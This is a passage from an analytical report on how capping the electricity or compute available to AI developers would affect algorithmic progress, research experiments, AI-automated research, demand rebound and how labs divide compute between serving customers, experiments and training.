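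The Rosetta Stone study comes closer to measuring progress at the frontier. It found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on its capability scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods and data would have added about 0.3 units a year with no growth in training computation. This suggests that progress would continue at a little over half its usual pace if computation stopped growing. The estimate has a wide range, from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or 18% to 91% of the usual pace.

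Progress at fixed computation also differs between tasks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score achievable with a given amount of pretraining. On four of six benchmarks, the limits estimated from earlier models also fit later ones well, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. Although a benchmark that older models had nearly mastered would leave later ones little room to improve, these results still make it hard to believe that a single rate of progress applies to all tasks.

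### Which improvements need more computation?

The Rosetta Stone estimate uses a single algorithmic multiplier for training runs of every size. If some methods save a lot of computation only in large runs, part of the measured progress came from growth in computation, and that part would stop if computation were capped.

Anson Ho explains why the usual estimates of gains in training efficiency look suspicious. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart. If efficiency had grown 10 times a year, training should have become about a million times more efficient over that period, yet the two models' designs are not very different.

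Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing efficiency by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Most of the inventions saved very little computation, and combining them saved less than the separate tests suggested. When the team reversed four of them at once in a modern model, efficiency fell 1.3-fold, not the 3.4-fold that the individual results predicted. Testing one old part at a time in a new design exaggerates how much each new part contributes. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than in the original Model T.

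They then compared two designs, the LSTM and the Transformer. An LSTM, the leading design before 2017, processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can access all the earlier tokens directly. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at about 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶.

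The Transformer's advantage therefore grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in computation. If that continued up to 10²³ operations, the advantage would reach about 14,000-fold. Anson Ho gets more than 20,000-fold by extending the fitted curves. So a design that looks moderately better in a small experiment could explain most of the progress in large models.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose benefits depended on scale. Until 2022, developers followed a rule that devoted too much computation to larger models and too little to more training text, and the resulting loss of efficiency grew with the size of training runs. Together, the changes they identified account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes provided 89% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

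If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, that would also explain why *Algorithmic progress in language models* found no clear slowdown in progress after the Transformer's release. The study estimates the Transformer's gain over other designs at only 7.2 times, about a fifth of all progress in nine years, and a one-time gain should have run out once developers had adopted it. If the advantage grows, developers would have continued to benefit every time they trained a larger model.

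Suppose a company invents nothing new and simply trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer, because the experts provide a constant twofold gain. If a cap stopped the company's computation from growing, its apparent progress would stop too.

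Removing the scale-dependent changes from their total leaves a gain of 2.6-fold over 11 years, or about 9% a year. The rate rises to 21% a year if the unexplained gap between their total and an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold was also independent of scale. In the first section's example, algorithms improved 3-fold a year, and AI advanced at two-thirds of its old pace under a power cap. If algorithms improved only 1.21-fold a year and performance per watt still grew 1.4-fold, the capped pace would be 1.4 × 1.21 = 1.7-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold if power kept doubling. That is 43% of the old pace, measured in logarithms. A cap would remove more of the old growth because more of it came from power than the usual estimates suggest.

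Future methods that work better at larger scale could make the loss even larger, because developers with capped computation would miss part of the benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training computation to use them. If computation is fixed at *T*, capability cannot exceed *T*², however good the algorithms become.

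The experiments can't establish that this pattern holds at the frontier. The team's largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and their LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ operations. The team extrapolated the results about a millionfold, to 10²³ operations, and the largest current runs use about a thousand times more. Better settings for the large LSTMs might have narrowed their gap with the Transformers, since few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs up. Both scale-dependent changes are also several years old, so the next important methods may not follow the same pattern.

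### How much comes from better data?

The experiments on Transformers also provide little evidence about training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains a large part of what people call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's recent model Qwen3, for example, has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to Qwen3's larger and more carefully targeted training data. Companies now pay experts to write difficult questions and worked answers, and they build practice versions of websites and computer systems for models to learn from.

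*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a more direct test of this idea. The experiment used one public training recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset. The 2019 data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were collecting text from across the web and using software to select the parts most likely to improve a model.

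For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data increased efficiency 12-fold, measured by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Improving the training recipe increased it only 3.7-fold. Together, the two changes multiplied efficiency by 1.57 each year, or by about 15 over six years.

This seems to contradict the scale-dependent account, which explains nearly all historical progress without better data. But Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed set of text, while the other experiment measured test scores. Training on well-chosen questions and explanations can improve a model's test scores a lot without making it much better at predicting ordinary web pages. In an online discussion of Millidge's essay, one of Gundlach's coauthors said their results do not explain improvements in capabilities more broadly.

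Unlike the Transformer's growing advantage, these data gains appeared without any increase in computation, so a cap would not remove them. A cap also would not stop companies from paying experts to write more training material. But *Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives two reasons why the gains may not last. Larger models have more capacity to learn from messy text, so careful filtering may help them less. And most of the datasets in the experiment were selections from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve that collection.

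Developers can get around the shortage of text by using models to generate synthetic data, but this takes computation. They often use a larger model as the teacher, which adds the computation needed to train and run it. They can avoid needing a larger teacher by training on answers that another model found by reasoning for longer, but the longer reasoning also takes extra computation. A developer with a fixed supply of power would have to take that computation from training, research or serving customers.

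### What would be left under a cap?

The most useful evidence compares models that used similar amounts of computation. In the small-model experiment, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, but the experiment covered only public data and pretraining. In a larger example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge, which implies that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. If OpenAI used larger models to produce the training data, the true gain was smaller.

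Another comparison tracks the cost of matching GPT-2. Training it cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat, a small open project, matched its performance for $73, or about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough breakdown:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from making better use of the hardware
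- 8-fold from better data

Excluding the hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or a factor of 1.9 a year. The breakdown is only a guess, and according to the essay, the third item should reach a ceiling because chips can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

These comparisons mostly leave out what companies do after pretraining. Epoch AI reports that the first reasoning models improved about as much on some benchmarks as they would have with ten times more training computation, although they also need more computation to answer each question. Anson Ho notes that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Both points suggest that a cap would leave substantial room for progress.

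When computation is fixed, 2 to 3 times a year seems a reasonable estimate of algorithmic progress. This is lower than Anson Ho's guess of 10 times a year, partly because he includes gains that depend on scale or on larger teacher models. Improvements after pretraining could raise the estimate, but nobody has measured them well.

Most of this progress is a baseline gain, but a shortage could change which methods researchers look for. They now work partly on keeping very large training runs stable, which would matter less if runs stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a long-term limit on computation might lead developers to find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. Those algorithms would be induced gains. But computation was already expensive before any shortage, so developers probably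 already use the ones that are easy to find.

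## Does a shortage of computation slow the search for better algorithms?

Researchers usually have to train models with a new method to find out whether it works, so finding ways to save computation also takes computation. A power shortage gives companies more reason to move people and money into work on efficiency, but it leaves those people with less computation for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Epoch AI that experiments accounted for 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs for 10%.

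### How easily can researchers replace experiments?

A team with fewer chips can partly make up for them by working out in advance which ideas are likely to fail, testing the rest on smaller models, and stopping disappointing runs early. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is how far companies shift between the two when their relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation, and companies respond by using 2% more computation per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, the inputs replace each other fairly easily. At 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, just as an extra driver adds nothing without a truck.

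A standard formula for research effort is

effort = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where *C* is experimental compute, *L* is research labor and σ is the elasticity. (At σ = 1, effort is the square root of *C* × *L*.) The table starts with *C*, *L* and effort all equal to 1, then halves the computation.

| Elasticity | Same labor | Twice the labor | Ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
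| 2.58 (easy substitution) | 0.73 | 1.15 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 (nearly fixed proportions) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Halving computation reduces research effort in every row unless the company adds researchers. If researchers can easily substitute for computation, the company needs about 62% more of them to restore the original effort. With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would only just restore it, and with nearly fixed proportions, extra researchers would make almost no difference.

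### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same.) They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training computation for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could check how much more of it the companies used per employee in response.

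Treating computation itself as the input gave an elasticity of 2.58. Replacing it with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

The answers differ because computation got cheaper per unit, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages because training runs were growing so fast. The companies spent a growing share of their money on computation. If the unit price is the right measure, this suggests that they were using computation to replace labor. If the price of a frontier-sized experiment is the right measure, they were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, so they probably couldn't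 do without it.

The data are too weak to settle which view is right. Whitfill and Wu had almost no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that research computing was nine times training computing. A constant error would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time could make both results wrong. The assumption is especially a problem for the estimate based on frontier-sized experiments. If research computing is always a third of training computing, adjusting for training computing leaves only differences in headcount, and the headcount figures include staff who don't do research.

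The higher elasticity isn't very stable either. It falls to 1.49 when the data is limited to 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when chip prices are calculated differently, which would make computation and labor poor substitutes, but only barely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive.

### Fewer experiments or smaller ones

Even if frontier-sized experiments are essential, a power cap might not slow research, depending on how companies divide their remaining computation. Suppose a company has 100 units of computation and uses 25 for its final training run and 75 for experiments, enough for three experiments as large as the final run. If a cap cuts its total to 50 and it keeps the final run at 25, it has enough left for only one experiment of that size. If it instead cuts the final run to 12.5, it has 37.5 left, which is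 still enough for three experiments as large as the final run they are meant to improve.

So the estimate that looks worse for a capped developer does not necessarily predict slower research. If research needs researchers and frontier-sized experiments in fixed proportions, a cap that shrinks training and experiments equally leaves research effort unchanged. But a company that wants to stay ahead of its competitors might cut experiments to protect its final training run.

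It is uncertain how large an experiment has to be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones, and more research could improve those extrapolations.

### How much computation past discoveries needed

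In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 pretraining methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each method, he added up the computation used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough information. Some of the methods took very little computation to develop.

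| Method | What it does | Operations used in experiments | Hardware speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | Provides the basic design of current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| FlashAttention | Reduces memory traffic when a model looks back at earlier tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads the memory needed for training across many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

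A single H100, running at 40% of its peak, could repeat all of the original Transformer experiments in about 28 hours. At 1,400 watts for the chip and its equipment, that would use 39 kilowatt-hours of electricity, costing about $3. ZeRO's developers could test it without training whole models, but they needed many chips at once.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 methods would have been possible under strict limits. About half needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. He concluded that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

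Any realistic power cap would be far looser than these limits. Eight H100s and their equipment draw about 11 kilowatts, while the 100-megawatt site described earlier holds about 51,000 H100s. Large developers under a power cap could still run almost any experiment in the catalogue, but fewer at a time.

This matters because most experiments fail. The catalogue covers only methods that worked and leaves out any failed attempts that researchers didn't publish. It also counts every method equally, although Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain they measured to two changes. Losing half of the methods could therefore reduce progress by much more or much less than half. But researchers with limited computation would adapt, for example by running their chips longer or abandoning bad ideas sooner. Barnett also thinks they might look for methods that take less computation to develop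 and suit smaller AI systems.

New methods have been taking more computation to develop. Among those that used a meaningful amount, the total grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the 1.3-fold annual improvement in computing performance per dollar. If the trend continues, developing a typical new method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. Researchers may have used up the discoveries that need little computation, in which case a lasting cap on computation would become more of an obstacle every year. Or they may have run larger experiments only because they had more chips, and could return to smaller ones without losing much.

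### Discovering a method and proving that it works

The original paper on a method often tests it only on small models. Before using the method in an expensive training run, a company has to check that it also helps large models. Barnett's figures leave out much of this later testing, such as the large tests that DeepSeek ran before training V3.

Small tests can also understate the benefit of a good idea if that benefit grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. A team that could run only small tests would still have preferred the Transformer to the older LSTM design, but it might have rejected a method whose benefit appeared only at a larger scale.

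A capped developer could therefore have plenty of ideas but be unable to run enough large tests to choose among them. More researchers would produce more ideas, but could also lengthen the queue for tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change made a model better.

### When AI systems do the research

AI companies increasingly use AI systems as researchers. Chan and colleagues collect several of the companies' self-reported claims about this. Anthropic says that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also says that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Google reports that it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, though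 to different degrees. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%, and OpenAI didn't say how large it had become.

The more a company automates its research, the less it can use labor to make up for a shortage of power, because AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments, while human researchers need very little electricity. In the earlier table, halving computation without changing the number of human researchers reduced research effort by 27% to 46%. If AI systems did all of the research, halving the power would halve both the labor and the experimental compute, so effort would fall by 50%, however easily labor could replace compute.

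AI models may be able to do research with fewer experiments by choosing them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight research problems, with up to 40 hours on one H100 for each. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote the code, so the scores mostly reflect judgment rather than programming skill. On average, the best human expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

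But this judgment takes electricity too. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which the H100 accounted for at most $100. Nearly all of the rest paid for running AI systems. Having an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments raised the total cost by 53%. It made the model an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, but the interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. Cost is only a rough guide to electricity use, because the price of using an AI model covers more than power. Still, extra thinking probably saves little or no power when the experiments are this small. It could save a lot when each experiment uses thousands of chips, since planning a large experiment may not take much more thought than planning a small one.

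The problems also came with clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a genuinely new component, and most of the better ones combined known methods. So the results suggest that AI systems can save experimental compute when improving on known techniques, but not that they can replace the experiments behind a new idea.

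A test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, supports the same conclusion. METR had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the agents found cheap improvements at first, then made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. More AI labor of the same quality would not have helped much.

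### Could AI researchers make up for the missing power themselves?

Better algorithms produce more capable AI researchers, which may then find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating AI progress without more people or computation. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. In their calculation:

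- Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points.
- To keep algorithms improving at the same pace, research effort must triple by the time efficiency has tripled, because ideas become harder to find.
- Each point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%.

The paper compares this with a survey of Anthropic's staff, who reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Leading models had gained about 16 points since Anthropic released its first coding agent in early 2025, so productivity rose 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.9-fold. The paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is probably rising. The loop doesn't appear strong enough to sustain itself yet, but it could become so later.

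*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a version of this argument that assumes a fixed stock of chips, so it is especially relevant to a power cap. When AI systems learn to do more kinds of research, the same chips have to cover more tasks. The number of AI researchers grows only if each one takes less computation to run. Efficiency growth was a tighter limit than capability growth in 80% of the paper's simulations. Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of them, but the author warns that this figure is not a real probability. The model leaves out any shortage of computation for experiments, so it probably overstates the progress a developer with capped power could make.

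Chips would also keep improving under a cap, letting companies run somewhat more AI researchers and more experiments on the same electricity. But if AI labor became very abundant, large tests would limit how fast research moved unless labor could easily replace them. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's current computing could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. With half that computing, the developer would still have an enormous workforce, but half as much computation to test its ideas.

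### How much slower could algorithmic progress become?

A rough calculation shows how large the loss could be. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort as an average of the growth in each input, weighted by spending. They put recent growth in both staff and experimental compute at about threefold a year, and cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the other two-thirds went to experimental compute, and a cap held power flat while performance per watt grew 1.4-fold a year and staff kept growing threefold, research effort would grow 3^(1/3) × 1.4^(2/3) ≈ 1.8-fold a year instead of threefold.

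Algorithmic progress would not slow that much immediately, because researchers build on everything they have learned so far. We assume, in line with the paper's calibration, that algorithmic efficiency rises in proportion to the total research ever done.

| Year under the cap | Gain in efficiency without the cap | Gain in efficiency with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 3.0 times | 2.1 times |
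| 3 | 3.0 times | 1.9 times |

After three years under the cap, algorithms would be 10 times as efficient as at the start, instead of 27 times. Developers would have this 2.7-fold loss in addition to the missing power. To offset it, the shortage would have to lead researchers to find an extra 39% improvement every year.

This estimate is fairly pessimistic because it assumes that research needs ever more computation even when training runs have stopped growing, and that labor can only partly replace computation. If experiments need to grow only as fast as training runs, the loss could be close to zero. But the estimate would be too optimistic if companies cut experiments to protect their final training runs, or if AI systems that depend on the same electricity supply replaced much of the growing human workforce.

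### When scarcity helps and when it hurts

A shortage of computation can speed up algorithmic progress only if companies have researchers who can move into efficiency work and aren't already doing something similar. Small experiments also have to be good enough to find and check new methods. These conditions are partly plausible, especially under a mild cap and at a company that has been wasteful with its experiments. But companies already had most of the incentive to save computation before any shortage, so there may be few easy improvements left.

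Algorithms would keep improving at about their usual pace if training runs and experiments stopped growing at the same time, and if results from smaller models remained a good guide. Progress would slow if the best new methods needed large tests, if companies cut experiments to keep their final runs large, or if AI systems did most of the research.

A strict cap that lasts several years seems most likely to slow the search for better algorithms, mainly because companies are automating research so quickly. The slowdown would probably be small in the first year. Researchers would still have untested ideas and enough chips to try many of them, and running smaller, better-planned experiments might offset much of the shortage.

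## What is the saved electricity used for?

An AI company that learns to do the same work with less electricity can use what it saves to serve more customers, run more experiments or train a larger model. It can also buy less power. Efficiency gains make up for a power shortage only to the extent that the savings go into research and training, since serving more customers doesn't make a model more capable.

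### Rebound, with and without a cap

Sometimes the extra use in a rebound is larger than the saving, so total consumption rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines increased coal consumption because they made coal worth using for more purposes. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes him as writing "The very contrary is the truth" about the idea that economical use of fuel reduces consumption.

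The paradox doesn't always hold. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* gives a counterexample from computing. Between 2010 and 2018, computation in the world's data centers grew by 550%, but their electricity use grew by only about 6% because efficiency improved about sixfold.

Whether an efficiency gain reduces total electricity use depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which the number of AI tasks rises when the price per task falls by 1%. Suppose the gain divides both the electricity and the price of each task by *g*. With an elasticity of ε, the number of tasks grows by a factor of *g*^ε, and total electricity use changes by a factor of *g*^(ε − 1). Total electricity use therefore rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

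The table applies this to a company that uses 100 megawatts to handle 100 million tasks a day and then halves both the electricity and the price of each task.

| Elasticity | Daily tasks without a cap | Power without a cap | Daily tasks with a 100-megawatt cap | Power with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 million | 71 MW | 141 million | 71 MW |
| 1 | 200 million | 100 MW | 200 million | 100 MW |
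| 1.5 | 283 million | 141 MW | 200 million | 100 MW |

With an elasticity of 1.5, the cap prevents a 41% rise in electricity use, and the company does twice as much work with the same power. It can't serve everyone who would buy at half the old price, so it cuts the price by only 37%. It keeps the difference between the new price and half the old one, which reflects the shadow price of power. With an elasticity of 0.5, the company doesn't have enough demand to use all its available power, so the cap has no effect until demand grows for some other reason.

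This calculation assumes that the price falls in proportion to electricity use. That is roughly true of a better algorithm but not of better cooling, which saves only electricity. By Patel's figures, halving the electricity an H100 uses would reduce its hourly cost by about 4%, which would attract few new customers. Without a cap on the electricity supply, new demand would therefore leave most of the saved electricity unused. But a company with a capped supply and idle chips would use the saved electricity to run more of them.

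Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues estimated the elasticity of demand for language models in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Their preliminary short-run estimates are just above 1, which they think leaves limited scope for the Jevons paradox. At an elasticity of 1.1, for example, halving both the electricity used per token and the price would raise total electricity use by only 7%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that demand was inelastic overall, but it found some evidence of the paradox among very cheap, fast models, which people started using for far more tasks.

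Demand probably responds more to lower prices in the long run, because companies need time to build products around cheaper computation. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that lower prices make new kinds of work worthwhile, so the system can stay congested even as each token gets cheaper. Customers also spend some of their savings on better models. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), which hosted a talk by Fradkin on this research, reports that the average price customers paid stayed fairly flat even as the price of a given level of intelligence fell.

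### Google's 33-fold saving

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier.

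The AI chips use 0.14 of the 0.24 watt-hours, and the processors and memory that support them use 0.06. Idle machines that Google keeps ready for busy periods use 0.02, and cooling and other overhead together use another 0.02. The measurement leaves out training, data storage, networks outside the data center and users' own devices. Google says in a footnote to *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* that nobody has independently verified the estimates.

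Google reports the median energy per prompt, but its total electricity use depends on the mean. To find the median, Google ranks its models by their average energy per prompt and takes the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. Moving ordinary questions to a smaller model can reduce this figure sharply even if the longest requests use as much energy as before. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts, such as those with very long texts, use a disproportionate share of the energy, so the median describes a typical prompt well.

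The average request could use far more energy than the median one. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reasoning, video and agentic tasks (in which a model works through many steps on its own) can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text request. If one request in 100 used 1,000 times as much energy as Google's median prompt, and the rest used the same amount as that prompt, the average would be 2.6 watt-hours, 11 times the median.

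Use of Google's models also grew quickly. Google (2025) reported that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month by May 2025, 50 times as many as a year earlier. TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before* reports that Google's data centers used 30.8 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2024. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) reports that this rose by 38% in 2025, to about 42 billion. Growth in the whole company's electricity demand sped up from 27% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

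Google's total electricity use rose despite the savings, but these figures don't prove that using less electricity per prompt caused the increase. Google's data centers also train models, run its other products and serve its cloud customers, and more people would have used Gemini anyway as it improved. The IEA reports that energy use per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centers worldwide used 50% more electricity in 2025, and data centers of all kinds used 17% more.

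### Longer answers and growing demand

People can only read so many answers a day, which limits how much computation a simple chatbot needs. Reasoning models raise this limit because they can use far more computation on each answer, for instance by trying several approaches, checking them and dropping the bad ones.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that demand for computation for reasoning AI has no natural limit. It predicts that even if hardware became another 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times, companies would probably use the gains for deeper reasoning and larger deployments. The paper may overstate this demand, because each extra unit of computation brings a smaller benefit, and customers will pay for more reasoning only while the improvement is worth the price.

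Still, demand has been growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates that if all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of AI computing, ran a large open model called Kimi K2.6, they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with fairly short inputs, or 500 million for requests with very long inputs. Epoch expects this supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. It estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year.

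The demand estimates are very rough. One assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as employees at Meta or Apple. Epoch doesn't know whether large or small models account for most of the growth. Some of the growth was a response to falling prices, so it would slow if prices stopped falling. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports sevenfold growth in the company's tokens over the year to May 2026, which is slower than Epoch's tenfold estimate but still twice as fast as supply.

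Google said in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that it was still "supply constrained". Developers processed 22 billion tokens a minute through its models, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year. This is close to Epoch's estimate of supply growth, as we would expect if a shortage of computing were limiting use.

A power cap would widen the gap. Epoch's 3.4-fold figure depends on new data centers. If power stayed flat, better chips alone would increase the supply of computing power about 1.4-fold a year. Even if better models also cut the computation per token to a third every year, the supply of tokens would grow only 4.2-fold a year. Customers could therefore use up all the electricity that efficiency saved, unless companies limited their use.

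### Serving, experiments and training

An AI company divides its electricity among serving customers, running experiments and doing final training runs. Experiments and training directly advance the frontier of AI, but running finished models mostly doesn't, unless the company uses them in its own research.

Suppose a laboratory uses 40% of its computation for customers, 50% for experiments and 10% for final training runs. These shares are assumptions, though they fit Ostrovsky's figures for final runs. Suppose the laboratory also wants to quadruple the computation in its final runs every year, which is the low end of the trend reported in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If its power supply stays constant and its performance per watt grows 1.4-fold a year, final runs soon take most of its computation.

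| Years under the cap | Total computation | Computation for final training runs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 140 | 40 | 29% |
| 2 | 196 | 160 | 82% |

After about 2.2 years, the final runs would need everything the laboratory had. If it kept giving customers 40%, it would have nothing left for experiments after 1.7 years. A real laboratory would stop well before that to keep some experiments going.

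### Taking computing from other users

A laboratory can also get more computing by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Even with xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta included, the total was probably less than half. The rest likely went to smaller developers, models for images or biology, and systems that choose which ads and posts people see.

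These estimates are tentative. Epoch converted the 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity that OpenAI disclosed into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The world total is between 12 and 16 million, depending on how long companies take to install the chips they buy.

In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. The deal gives Anthropic more computing without requiring new power. But the computing comes from another frontier developer, so the deal does not increase the top five developers' combined share of computing.

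To show how long such growth could last, Epoch imagines that the two leading laboratories start with 20% of the world's AI computing. If they quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples, they double their share in about 2.5 years and reach around 80% within five. Under a power cap, they would reach 80% much sooner, because the world total would grow only as fast as performance per watt:

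years = ln(0.80 / 0.20) / ln(laboratories' growth / world growth)

With fourfold growth for the laboratories and 1.4-fold for the world, this gives ln 4 / ln 2.86, or 1.3 years.

| Annual growth in the two laboratories' computing | Years to reach 80% if the world total triples annually | Years to reach 80% if world power is flat |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold | Never | 1.8 |
| 2-fold | Never | 3.9 |

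Even 1.3 years may be an overestimate. If companies kept replacing their chips every five years, average performance per watt would barely rise in the first year, and the two laboratories would need 77% of the world's computing after one year to keep quadrupling their own.

Laboratories could sustain the growth of training for longer by also moving some of their computing from customers and experiments to final training runs. If final runs take 10% of the two laboratories' computing, they take 2% of the world's. If the laboratories raised their share of world computing to 60% and used a quarter of that share for final runs, those runs would have 15% of the world's computing, enough to keep growing fourfold a year for 1.9 years. Even if the laboratories used every AI chip in the world only for final runs, they could maintain that growth for 3.7 years. After that, training could grow only as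 fast as performance per watt.

### Customers pay for the next expansion

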